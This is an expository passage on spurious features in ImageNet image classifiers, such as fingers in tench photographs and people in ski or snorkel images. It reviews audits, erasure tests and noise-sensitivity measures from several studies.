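Single labels would also cause a new problem, because a photograph of an angler with a tench fits both "tench" and "person". If the organisers had searched for "person" and asked workers only whether the picture contained one, such a photograph could have ended up in either class.

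Allowing several labels per image would solve that. The usual method replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}} ,$$

so the probabilities no longer have to sum to one. The network can answer yes to both "tench" and "person" for the angler, and yes only to "person" for the empty hand. It could also answer no to everything, which means that the separate outputs remove the forced choice even without a person class.

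The correlation also survives this change. With separate outputs and the cross-entropy loss, the rule for updating the weights has the same form as before, with $t_i$ now equal to 1 for every label that applies. The angler's photograph still has $t_{\text{tench}} = 1$, so it still raises the weight from the hand to "tench". A person label might even make people easier for the network to detect, and so easier to use as a cue for fish. The closest evidence comes from ImageNet-21k, which has classes for bird feeders and some other such cues. Neuhaus and colleagues found that dependence on spurious features was weaker there but did not disappear. That comparison also changes the number of images and classes, so it cannot isolate the effect of a missing label.

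### Is context a fair cue?

One can object that this doesn't need fixing, because if photographs of tench usually show anglers, a classifier that ignores them throws away information. In the example of the 16 fish, someone who always guessed "one of the other 11" would be right 69% of the time. Guessing "one of the five" whenever a person is visible, and "one of the other 11" otherwise, would raise the accuracy to 83%.

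Real networks can gain from context too. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, including fish, and trained networks on pictures with the object removed. These networks still classified about 40–50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Some photographs may not be recognisable without context. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts judged 10.8% of the fish images too blurry or poor for reliable identification.

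The usual reply is that conditions change. An underwater camera photographs tench with nobody holding them, so the rule about people would miss every one. The rule could also fail in an app for anglers, even though the pictures there look much more like ImageNet's. If users hold up every fish they catch, a person is equally common with all species and doesn't help tell them apart. Applied to the 16 classes in equal numbers, the rule would always guess "one of the five" and be right 31% of the time.

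Xiao and colleagues measured a similar loss by cutting out objects and pasting them onto new backgrounds. For networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with backgrounds from random classes than with backgrounds from the object's own class. Training on random backgrounds made a network much more robust to such changes but lowered its accuracy on the original photographs. Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on where people will use the classifier.

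The objection also assumes that training gives context only the weight it deserves. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They generated training data in which one feature always determined the label, while a second, numerically larger feature agreed with it 90% of the time. The best possible classifier needs only the first feature. In the test data, they reversed the second feature's relation to the label. A linear model trained in the ordinary way classified every training example correctly, but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It had relied on the larger feature and memorised random noise to handle the exceptions.

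Gradient descent on data like this favours the smallest weights that separate the classes by a given margin, so it favours features with larger numerical values, which need less weight. Puli and colleagues argue that many recognition tasks resemble their example, because the object in the picture determines the label. This is less clearly true of fish photographs, because a tenth of them are too poor for an expert to identify the fish.

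Hermann and colleagues compared networks with the statistical optimum. They trained ResNet-18 to classify birds pasted onto backgrounds, with the bird itself predicting the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. An optimal classifier would also have used the background, but less than the network did. Counts of people alone aren't enough to make the same comparison for the tench, because the optimum also depends on how often the visible fish is enough to determine the label.

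## Fingers in the tench class: what networks respond to and whether they need it

If a classifier treats fingers as part of a tench, it should do badly on a tench in a landing net with no fingers visible. This would be simple to check with new photographs, but most of the evidence comes from studies that looked for patterns that raise the classifier's score for tench. Those studies agree fairly well and leave open whether the network can recognize a tench without fingers.

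### Patterns that raise the tench's score

Brendel and Bethge designed BagNets so that one can read off which parts of a photograph support which class. A BagNet takes hundreds of overlapping patches from the photograph, at most 33 by 33 pixels each, and gives every patch a score for each of the 1,000 classes. It scores a patch without any information about the rest of the picture. If $s_i(q)$ is the score of patch $q$ for class $i$, and there are $P$ patches, the logit is simply the average:

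$$z_i = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{q=1}^{P} s_i(q) .$$

A BagNet's logit can be divided exactly among the patches of a picture, whereas in an ordinary network any such division is approximate because distant parts of the picture interact. Brendel and Bethge came across the fingers by looking at the patches that scored highest for tench.

This is good evidence that the fingers raise the score, but the highest-scoring patches may not supply most of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph has 600 patches. Ten show fingers and score 30 each, 150 show the fish's body and score 6 each, and the rest score 0. The fingers would fill the list of top patches but contribute only 0.5 to the logit, while the fish would contribute 1.5.

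Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) examined an unmodified network, InceptionV1, with a visualisation tool called Summit. Each layer of the network has many channels, and each channel responds to one pattern anywhere in the picture. For every photograph in a class, Summit finds each channel's highest value and uses these values to identify the most active channels. It then counts how often each channel is among them, and estimates which channels in one layer contribute most to those in the next. The result is a graph of the patterns that the network detects in that class.

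The graph for the tench had many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Detectors for fish bodies and scales appeared only from the middle layers on. Hohman and colleagues then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous, and found no people detectors in its graph. This shows that the network's people detectors are not active for every fish.

It doesn't show how much those detectors matter to the tench's logit, since later layers may ignore them when they score fish.

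One can also start from the other end, by altering a photograph until the network classifies it as a tench and seeing what has appeared, as Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues did in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022). They start from a photograph $x_0$, treat every colour value as a number between 0 and 1, and search for the picture $x$ with the highest tench probability within a fixed budget of change:

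$$\max_x \; \ln p_{\text{tench}}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\sum_m |x_m - x_{0,m}|^{1.5}\Big)^{1/1.5} \le \varepsilon .$$

Their usual budget is $\varepsilon = 50$. That would let each value in a picture of 150,528 values change by about 0.018 if the search spread the change evenly.

The exponent of 1.5 determines where the changes go. Changing a single value by 1 uses 1 unit of the budget whatever the exponent. Changing 100 values by 0.01 each uses 1 unit with an exponent of 1, but only 0.22 with 1.5 and 0.1 with 2. Slight changes to the whole background therefore use little of the budget with an exponent of 2, while an exponent of 1 tends to produce a few pixels in garish colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose 1.5 as a compromise, and it was rated the most realistic of the three in a survey of 18 machine-learning researchers.

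On an ordinary network this search fails because it finds faint noise that raises the tench probability without producing anything recognisable. They therefore used a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training photographs include changes chosen to mislead it. To fool such a network, the search has to produce something that looks like the target class. Adversarial training also makes the network less accurate. This one classified 57.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for a standard ResNet-50.

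When Boreiko and colleagues altered photographs to make a network more likely to classify them as "tench", human fingers and faces appeared in some of the results. None of the original photographs showed a tench, so the network must have stored some association between fingers and that class. The researchers show three starting photographs for the tench and don't say how often fingers appeared overall.

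They studied another class, the Granny Smith apple, more closely. Text-like marks kept appearing in pictures altered to push classifiers towards that class, so they searched its 1,300 training photographs and found watermarks in 90, including 53 from the agency iStockphoto. They then added an imitation iStockphoto watermark to the test images. A standard ResNet-50's precision for Granny Smith (the share of its Granny Smith predictions that were right) fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. The precision of another, much more accurate network fell from 90.3% to 68.3%, but it recognised just as many real apples as before.

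No network could need the watermark to recognise a Granny Smith, since 93% of the training photographs don't have one. The watermark still led networks to classify other objects as Granny Smiths. Fingers could have the same effect for the tench, but Boreiko and colleagues show only the altered pictures and some training photographs for that class. They report no test of adding fingers to other images.

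Image generators offer weaker evidence. Generators trained on ImageNet, such as BigGAN, often include hands or a blurred angler in their pictures of tench. But a generator's task is to imitate the photographs in a class, so if most of them show an angler, drawing one is correct. We can learn about the photographs from its pictures, but very little about how a classifier distinguishes a tench from a sturgeon.

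### What new photographs of tench could settle

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a set of images that share something a person can describe and on which a classifier does significantly worse than on the rest. According to the popular account, images of tench without people should be a blindspot.

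Judging a suspected blindspot by the errors that suggested it can be misleading. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A program that searches for errors might return only the other 10%, which would suggest that the classifier fails whenever a person stands next to a zebra. It is safer to describe the suspected group in words, collect new images that fit the description and measure the classifier's accuracy on those.

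For the tench, this means new photographs of the fish in someone's hands, in a landing net and underwater.

A classifier that needed fingers to recognize a tench would fail on most of the photographs of tench in nets or underwater. If it got most of them right, the fish or something else in the picture must have been enough.

A landing net is also a sign of angling, so if ImageNet's tench photographs often include nets, a network could use the net in place of the angler. The underwater photographs would have neither, but murky water or weeds half hiding the fish could also make them harder to classify. A few extra errors on these photographs would not necessarily come from the missing angler.

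The number of photographs matters too. If the true accuracies were 95% with an angler and 85% without, a test with 40 photographs of each kind would usually miss the difference. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 140 photographs of each kind. Counting correct answers would also miss any drop in the probability the network assigns to "tench" that doesn't change its prediction.

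PlaneSpot, a method proposed by Plumb and colleagues, is meant to find such weaknesses without anyone having to suspect them first. For all images of a class, it takes the outputs of the network's last layer before the logits and compresses them to two dimensions. It then groups nearby images, taking into account the network's confidence about each, and ranks the groups by their number of errors and their error rate.

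Researchers tested PlaneSpot and three other methods by training networks on photographs from another dataset, COCO, after deliberately mislabelling certain groups, such as elephants with people. PlaneSpot found 48% of these planted blindspots on average, and the other methods found between 9% and 38%. All four did worse when a group was defined by two things, such as an elephant and a person, than by one. Failing to find a problem with tench photographed without people would therefore be only weak evidence that there isn't one. Testing the network directly on new photographs would give better evidence.

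Even a direct test on photographs of tench couldn't reveal whether the classifier also gives the label "tench" to an angler with no tench.

### People without the fish

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for this type of error across all 1,000 classes. Their method starts from each neural feature's contribution to the logit, $c_j(x) = w_{ij}\, r_j(x)$, a product Singla and Feizi also used.

They compute the average contribution $\bar c_j$ over the class's training photographs and then ask how individual photographs differ from that average. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction in which the photographs differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and so on. Each direction $v_l$ is a list of 2,048 numbers, one per neural feature, so it can combine a feature for hands with one for faces and one for jackets. The component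 score is

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\,\big(c_j(x) - \bar c_j\big)\Big) .$$

The second bracket measures how far the photograph lies from the average along direction $l$. The first converts that distance into points of logit. With this definition, the scores add up exactly to the logit:

$$z_i(x) = b_i + \sum_j \bar c_j + \sum_l \alpha_l(x) .$$

For example, suppose there are only two neural features, the direction is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and a photograph's contributions exceed the class averages by 1.6 and 1.2. The first bracket is $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$ and the second is $0.8 \times 1.6 + 0.6 \times 1.2 = 2$, so the component score is $1.4 \times 2 = 2.8$. This equals $1.6 + 1.2$, the amount by which the photograph's logit exceeds the average.

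To find out what a direction stands for, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain grey image and change its pixels to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible while keeping the total change small. As in the counterfactual method, they use an adversarially trained network, so the result is a recognisable picture rather than noise. Starting from grey is a stricter test than starting from a photograph, because nothing in the grey image can suggest the pattern in advance.

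For each class, they did this for the 128 directions with the most variation and kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A researcher then looked at each picture, the five training photographs with the highest component scores, and heatmaps showing where the scores came from. A direction counted as spurious only if its picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs shared that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for the whole dataset. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

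Neuhaus and colleagues record the tench feature as "humans". It is the first component, the direction in which the tench photographs vary most. They also record people for three of the other angling fish: "humans/hands" for the barracouta, "humans" for the sturgeon and "humans in white shirts" for the gar.

To check such features on real photographs, they built a test set called Spurious ImageNet. It covers 100 of the 322 features, one per class, with 75 photographs each. Going by their descriptions, 34 of the 100 features are people or parts of people. They took most of the photographs from OpenImages, a separate collection of 9 million images, which they sorted by component score. Two people had to agree that a photograph contained the spurious feature and not the class object, so the tench's 75 photographs show people and no tench.

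To score a network on these photographs, they use the area under the curve, or AUC. For the tench, this is the probability that a randomly chosen validation photograph of a tench gets a higher tench probability than a randomly chosen photograph from the set of people:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(p_{\text{tench}}(\text{tench photograph}) > p_{\text{tench}}(\text{person photograph})\big) .$$

The 50 validation photographs of tench and 75 photographs of people make 3,750 pairs. A score of 1 means the network ranks the tench photograph higher in every pair, and 0.5 means its ranking is no better than chance. A network that recognised the fish should score very close to 1, since only the tench photographs contain it.

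Most networks trained only on ImageNet-1k averaged between 0.75 and 0.88 over the 100 classes, and the two with adversarial training scored 0.63 and 0.65. Neuhaus and colleagues show the tench's own score only as a bar in a chart, without a number, so these averages don't measure the tench class itself.

A high AUC can also hide many errors, because it compares probabilities and ignores which class has the highest one. For the class "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, one strong network had an AUC of 0.93 but still classified more than 70% of the photographs without a quill as "quill". It generally gave these photographs a lower "quill" probability than it gave photographs of real quills.

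However, a photograph entered the set only if it fooled at least two of four networks, so these are people who look like a tench to a classifier, picked from a very large collection. They prove that the error happens, but not how often a network would label an ordinary angler a tench. For three other classes, Neuhaus and colleagues gathered ten photographs each without using any network to select them, and their adversarially trained network still mislabeled 6 of 10 for hummingbird, 8 for gondola and 7 for flagpole. They report no such check for the tench.

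### Why a network can do both

A network could recognise a tench that nobody is holding and also classify a photograph of only a person as a tench, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the tench logit averages 10 over the class's training photographs, 60% of which include an angler. A visible angler adds 2 and a missing one subtracts 3, which balances out over the class. A missing fish subtracts 5, and the strongest rival class always has a logit of 6. The tench logit is then 10 − 3 = 7 for a fish alone and 10 + 2 − 5 = 7 for an angler alone, which is above the rival's 6 in both cases.

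| Photograph | Tench logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Angler with tench | 12 | Tench |
| Tench alone | 7 | Tench |
| Angler alone | 7 | Tench |
| Neither | 2 | Rival class |

This network would correctly label every tench in a net or underwater, but it would also mislabel an angler without a fish. The angler has a strong effect, adding 5 points to the tench logit, but the network can recognize a clearly visible tench without one. If murky water lowered the logit by another 2 points, the network would mislabel a tench with no angler but still correctly label one in an angler's hands, so its dependence on the angler would show up only in poor photographs.

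The class "puck" is an example of stronger dependence. An ice-hockey puck is tiny in most photographs and sometimes not visible at all, whereas the players are large. One network classified all 75 photographs of hockey players without a puck as "puck", and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that it never learned the object. A tench is large and usually fills a good part of the frame, so a network had much more to learn from. Measuring how much it learned would require testing it on photographs of tench without people.

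### Two audits with different answers

Singla and Feizi's audit, in which crowd workers judged five neural features per class, found no spurious feature for the tench, but Neuhaus and colleagues found one that ranks first. The two studies differed in the same way on 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including the gar.

Part of the explanation is that the two audits used different methods to select what to examine. Singla and Feizi took the neural features with the highest average contribution to the logit, whereas the other audit used principal components, which pick out what varies from one photograph to the next. Suppose that in five tench photographs, a feature for the fish's body contributes 5 every time, and a feature for hands contributes 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0. The body ranks first by average (5 against 1.8), but its contribution doesn't vary, so the principal components would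 pick up only the hands. Ranking by average can therefore easily miss a feature that appears in about half of a class's photographs, which principal component analysis is likely to find.

A ranking of single neural features can also fill up with near-copies. For the badger class, three of the top five features had the same five most activating photographs, which left fewer places for other features. Components at right angles to each other overlap much less.

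The two audits used different networks, so Neuhaus and colleagues repeated their analysis on Singla and Feizi's network. For the king snake, the five neural features all responded to nearly the same thing, and workers marked all of them as core. The principal components of the same network included one for hands, presumably because people often hold these snakes in photos. For this class, at least, the difference between the audits came from the method, not the network.

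The human judgements were noisy as well. For the bridegroom class, workers labelled three of four very similar neural features spurious and the fourth core, mostly by votes of three to two. Tench images pose an added difficulty because fingers touch the fish, so a worker could easily think a heatmap covering both marks the fish.

Singla and Feizi looked for any spurious feature among five candidates, and Neuhaus and colleagues looked for features strong enough to trigger the label alone. Neither audit tried to show that a class has no spurious features, so a blank entry for the tench means only that none of the five candidates looked spurious to most of the workers. The component for humans should count for more than the blank entry because it is positive evidence, backed by real photographs that several networks misclassified.

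### What more classes change

If the missing "person" label causes the problem, a network trained with more labels should do better. ImageNet-21k, the full database, has classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, all of which are spurious features for classes in ImageNet-1k. It also has categories for people. Neuhaus and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone, on ImageNet-21k alone, and on ImageNet-21k followed by further training (fine-tuning) on ImageNet-1k. These are some of the mean AUCs over the 100 classes:

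| Network | 1k only | 21k, then 1k | 21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 | – |
| Swin-B | – | 0.877 | 0.808 |

For the first three networks, training on the larger database closed between half and three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score, and fine-tuning reversed some of that gain. However, DeiT3-S did slightly worse after starting from ImageNet-21k, and Swin-B scored higher after fine-tuning than before.

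Neuhaus and colleagues think the gain depends on whether the larger database labels the spurious feature separately. Flags fit this explanation, since the ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k was much better at telling a flag from a flagpole than the same type of network with ImageNet-1k's classes. Even with a label for each, it still had trouble telling the two apart.

The evidence is weaker for people. The averages also include features such as twigs, snow and handwriting, so they could rise without any improvement on the 34 features that involve people. The class "pole", whose spurious feature is people with bare arms and legs, remained difficult after fine-tuning. Neuhaus and colleagues list it among four classes whose AUC can be as low as 0.5, so having categories for people somewhere in the training data evidently did not solve the problem for that class.

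Categories such as "bridegroom" or "fisherman" don't label every person in the database. The angler in a tench photograph still has no label, and much the same is true of flags on flagpoles. To test the effect of labeling people, researchers would have to train two networks on the same photographs, one with people labeled and one without, and compare them on images of anglers without fish and fish without anglers.

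## Rocking chairs and things people wear, ride or hold: tests that erase the object

In 2015, engineers at Google published pictures made by changing random noise step by step until an image classifier recognised a chosen object. The dumbbells in these pictures had muscular arms attached. The engineers suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

An arm evidently raised that network's score for "dumbbell", much as fingers raise the score for "tench". We can't tell from the pictures whether the network would recognise a dumbbell lying on a gym floor or label a bare arm "dumbbell". For objects that people wear, ride or hold, researchers have come closer to an answer by erasing the object from photographs and recording whether a network still names it.

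Skis, sunglasses and rocking chairs are made for people to use, so a person belongs in an ordinary picture of them in a way that an angler doesn't belong in a picture of a tench. Faces appear in more than half of ImageNet's clothing photographs. The person also tends to hide the object. A child in a rocking chair covers the seat and much of the back, whereas an angler holds the fish up to the camera. The person is often bigger than the object too, so a skier takes up far more of the picture than the skis do.

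### Is the child part of the chair?

To test whether a network uses the person or the object, someone has to decide which is which. Crowd workers did this in the audit behind the dataset Salient ImageNet. For each neural feature, they saw photographs, heatmaps and an altered copy of each photograph. A program had changed the copy's pixels to push the feature's value as high as possible, which exaggerates whatever the feature responds to. In one example from Singla and Feizi, the heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the altered copy shows that the feature responds to the wires.

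In their instructions, Singla and Feizi told workers that a baby is not part of a bassinet and that legs are not part of a maillot. By the same rule, a child is not part of a rocking chair. They had first defined a feature as spurious if it could be removed without changing the label, but workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog with hidden legs is still recognisable as a dog.

The altered copies should help most where a person touches the object, because a heatmap will often cover both. But the workers seem to have paid little attention to the copies. In the study of the first 232 classes, their written reasons used "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", which referred to the copies, only 29 times. The workers may therefore have wrongly labeled as core some features that respond to hands or laps.

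In 342 of the 357 classes with a spurious feature, the workers also found a core feature. In the other 15, all five features were spurious. The rocking chair is not among the 15, so the workers judged at least one of its five features to be part of the chair. But a network that detects rockers and armrests well could still give weight to the person sitting in the chair.

The class "band aid" shows that spurious features can strongly influence a network even when it also has a core feature. Singla and Feizi ran their noise test on the 65 training photographs that most activated each feature. They used noise rather than black patches because the network had never trained on pictures with such patches. With noise over one spurious feature, a standard ResNet-50 classified 27 fewer of the 65 photographs correctly, and with noise over another, 28 fewer. Noise over a core feature reduced the number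 by only four, although the total strength of the noise was about the same as in the second case.

A plaster is usually wrapped around a finger, the spurious cue in this class, so a soft mask over the finger may well also cover part of the plaster. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* describes this kind of overlap as a flaw of the earlier masks. For its own measurements, it widens the mask of the core region and treats everything outside the widened mask as non-core.

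### Fifteen difficult classes

Masks can't be drawn from core features for the 15 classes that have none, so in 2022 Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had crowd workers trace the objects in these classes by hand for *Hard ImageNet*. The classes are ski, snorkel, sunglasses, swimming cap, miniskirt, seat belt, balance beam, horizontal bar, volleyball, hockey puck, baseball player, dog sled, howler monkey, patio, and the space bar of a keyboard.

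The first ten are things people wear or use in sport, and the researchers call people a common spurious cue in the dataset. They name skiers and snow as cues for skis, people and water for snorkels, and legs for miniskirts. In one picture of gymnastics apparatus, the network's heatmap highlights the gymnast. The researchers don't name a cue for sunglasses, swimming caps or seat belts, but the wearer is the obvious candidate. For the puck, they mention the stick and the ice, and Neuhaus and colleagues also found the players.

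People matter less in the other classes. The five features for dog sled respond to dogs and trees, and those for patio respond to windows, walls and furniture. Howler monkeys usually appear among dense leaves, and the space bar sits below more conspicuous keys. Baseball player is unusual because the person is the labelled object, and the researchers suspect that networks recognise the grass and dirt of the field.

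Moayeri and colleagues chose these classes because, for each one, none of the top five features in one adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a core feature. They don't claim that these classes have the strongest spurious cues in ImageNet.

Skis and pucks are hard to trace, so workers first had to pass an exam. The researchers scored each outline by its intersection over union (IoU), the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. Workers needed at least 0.65 to continue. The finished dataset has outlines for 19,097 training photographs and 750 validation photographs. Five workers outlined the object in each validation photograph, and a pixel counted as part of the object if most of them included it.

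### Erasing the object

Moayeri and colleagues used the outlines to remove the object from a photograph in three ways. They painted the object grey, painted its whole bounding box grey, or covered the box with an adjacent piece of the picture. Then they checked whether a network still predicted the original class.

As a comparison they used RIVAL10, a set of photographs from 20 ImageNet classes that correspond to the ten everyday categories of another benchmark, CIFAR-10. Both sets come with outlines, and the networks chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes in both cases. These are the percentages of photographs that four of the networks assigned to the original class:

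| Network | Photographs | Intact | Object grey | Box grey | Box covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Hard ImageNet | 80.6 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| | Comparison | 87.0 | 30.1 | 25.2 | 18.5 |
| ConViT | Hard ImageNet | 79.9 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| | Comparison | 85.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 16.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | Hard ImageNet | 57.7 | 37.1 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| | Comparison | 78.7 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
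| VGG-16 | Hard ImageNet | 71.8 | 46.6 | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| | Comparison | 76.7 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

When the object was greyed out, Swin named it about a quarter less often on Hard ImageNet and about two-thirds less often on the comparison set. The older convolutional networks, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16, almost never named the missing object in the comparison photographs, but they still named it in more than a third of the Hard ImageNet photographs.

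An erased image arguably has no right answer, and "ski" is a reasonable guess for a skier whose skis are missing. Moayeri and colleagues concede that it may be unreasonable to fault a network for this, and suggest looking instead at its confidence in the original class, which should at least fall sharply when the object is erased. They averaged the probability of that class and found the same pattern, with a much smaller drop on Hard ImageNet than on the comparison set.

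This reply helps, but "ski" will still get a high probability if no other class fits a skier on a slope. The comparison set is a better defence, because its erased photographs have no right answer either, and the networks rarely chose the original class there. But a gymnast in mid-air fits only a few classes, far fewer than an empty sky where an aeroplane used to be. A person shown that gymnast would probably guess a piece of gymnastics apparatus too.

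Greying out a pair of sunglasses leaves a grey shape that still looks like sunglasses, so a network might recognise the object from its silhouette. The researchers therefore also greyed out the whole bounding box, which hides the shape. For Swin, this made a difference of only about one percentage point on Hard ImageNet, and covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture took off less than another point. DenseNet-161 lost seven points when the box replaced the outline, so the shape may have helped that network somewhat. But a box around a ski or a snorkel also covers part of the person, which would remove some of the spurious cue along with the silhouette.

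A version of this test also happens by accident, without anyone painting over the object, because ImageNet photographs are usually resized and cropped to their central square. In the comparison set, this never removed more than a quarter of an object, but in Hard ImageNet it sometimes removed the object entirely. When a network labels such a photograph correctly, it is naming something that isn't in its input.

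The erasure results strongly suggest that networks can often recognize these classes from the surroundings alone. They don't show how much of this is due to people, because the percentages pool skis and sunglasses with howler monkeys and patios. They also don't show whether a network needs the surroundings. Swin lost 19 points when the object turned grey, so it was using the object in some of the photographs.

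### Noise on the object and noise around it

Moayeri and colleagues' second measure leaves the object in place and disturbs it slightly. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022) introduced the measure, called relative foreground sensitivity or RFS, together with RIVAL10. Let $a_b$ be a network's accuracy with noise on the background only, and $a_f$ its accuracy with noise on the object only. Then

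$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_b - a_f}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_b + a_f}{2} .$$

A network that depends mainly on the object will do worse when the noise is on the object, so its score will be positive. The denominator is the largest gap possible at a given average accuracy. Suppose a network gets 95% right with noise on the background and 85% with noise on the object. The average is 90%, and the two accuracies could have been at most 20 points apart (100% and 80%), so a gap of 10 points gives a score of 0.5. Without this correction, a network that noise barely affects would score near zero, as if it relied equally on the object and the background.

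On the comparison set, the four networks in the table scored between 0.31 and 0.80. On Hard ImageNet all four were negative, from −0.01 for Swin to −0.53 for VGG-16, which means that noise around the object harmed performance more than noise on it.

Object size complicates this result. If every pixel gets noise of the same strength, a background that fills most of the picture gets much more noise in total than a puck does. If both get the same total instead, the noise on the puck is far more intense. Each method biases the result differently, so the researchers tried both. Networks generally scored lower on Hard ImageNet with either method. The exception was a set of networks whose last layer the researchers had retrained for the two datasets. These networks scored about the same on both datasets when the fixed total was small.

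*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* adapted the formula to its own masks and tested 42 networks on ImageNet as a whole. All scored above zero, from 0.12 to 0.57. The masks and photographs differ too much from those of Hard ImageNet for an exact comparison, but networks seem more sensitive to the object than to its surroundings in most classes, which makes the negative scores on Hard ImageNet unusual.

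### Where the heatmap falls

The third measure uses GradCAM, a common method for making attribution maps, which score each pixel by its importance to the prediction. Moayeri and colleagues kept the pixels that scored above 0.5 and calculated the IoU between that region and the traced object. For DenseNet-161, the IoU was 18% on Hard ImageNet and 44% on the comparison set. For VGG-16, it was 17% and 30%.

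This is the weakest of the three measures, because small objects get low scores even from a perfect network. If an object covers 2% of the picture and the heatmap covers all of it but spreads over 10% of the picture, the IoU is only 20%. Swin's overlap was also very low on both sets, at 4% and 7%, yet greying out the object in the comparison photographs lowered its accuracy by 57 points. GradCAM therefore seems to be a poor guide to what the network relies on, at least for Swin.

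The heatmaps are more useful for finding things the network may be using as signs of the object. The researchers sorted the photographs by how much the heatmap overlapped the object, then looked at those where it missed. These photographs led them to suspect the gymnast and the legs.

### Photographs that nobody altered

Sorting ordinary photographs by how strongly the spurious cues appear in them avoids the need for artificial images. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the training photographs of each Hard ImageNet class by the values of its five spurious neural features. Pictures without snow or skiers rank near the bottom for skis, as do pictures without people or water for snorkels. A standard ResNet-50 was less accurate on these low-ranked pictures.

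*Spuriosity Rankings* (2023) extended this to the 357 classes with at least one spurious feature. For a class with a set $S$ of spurious features, the score of photograph $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \frac{r_j(x) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} ,$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ over the class. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a feature with large values from dominating the average. Across 89 networks, accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the photographs with the lowest scores than on those with the highest. The same classes tended to show large gaps in all the networks, which suggests that the cause lies more in the photographs than in the way each network learned from them.

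The gap was reversed for a minority of classes. This can happen when a cue is even more typical of another class, as with the jets of water that accompany both fountains and fireboats. High-scoring photographs in these classes also often had wrong labels or showed several objects.

The low-scoring photographs may differ in other ways. Skis without a skier might be leaning against a wall or stacked in a shop, and either setting could make them harder to recognise, regardless of the missing skier. Sorting real photographs doesn't control for such differences. Erasing does, but it makes the images less realistic, so it is reassuring that the two approaches agree.

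### Small objects and objects off to the side

The objects in Hard ImageNet take up much less of the picture than those in the comparison set, and most are further from its centre. Moayeri and colleagues think this is why networks favour the surroundings. But the howler monkey and the baseball player are relatively large and central, so size and position can't explain every case.

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested this idea on all 1,000 classes. They gave each class a size score, which is the average share of the picture that the object's bounding box covers, and a centre score, which is higher when the box is closer to the middle. Balance beam had the lowest size score and volleyball had the lowest centre score, and both are Hard ImageNet classes.

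They then removed the objects from the validation photographs. One program traced the object inside each bounding box, and another filled the hole with plausible background so that no grey patch or silhouette remained. ConvNeXt-Base, an accurate convolutional network, classified the edited photographs. It tended to predict the missing object's class more often in classes with small, off-centre objects, but the correlation was weak.

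Fatima and colleagues picked out 11 classes at the top of that list that the network still often predicted without the object: snorkel, bobsled, maypole, potter's wheel, gondola, bearskin, volleyball, basketball, canoe, geyser and yellow lady's slipper, an orchid. The first nine are things that people wear, ride, hold or otherwise use. I would not infer a precise proportion from this, but it fits well with the idea that such objects appear with recognisable people and settings.

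A correlation between classes can't separate size from everything else that distinguishes a volleyball from a toyshop. Fatima and colleagues therefore also cut the objects out, resized them and pasted them onto backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. Each picture was 224 pixels wide. The background came either from the object's own photograph or from a different, randomly chosen class, and the object went in the centre or the top right corner. ConvNeXt-Base, which gets 85.9% of the ordinary photographs right, had these accuracies:

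| Width of object | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 84 pixels | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 56 pixels | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

When the object was in the centre, the wrong background lowered performance by 12 points if the object was large and by 39 if it was small. So the less visible the object is, the more a network's answer depends on the surroundings, as one would expect if it adds up evidence from both. Position mattered less than size, though in one of the researchers' examples the network recognised a tench in the centre of the picture but labelled it "zucchini" when they moved it away.

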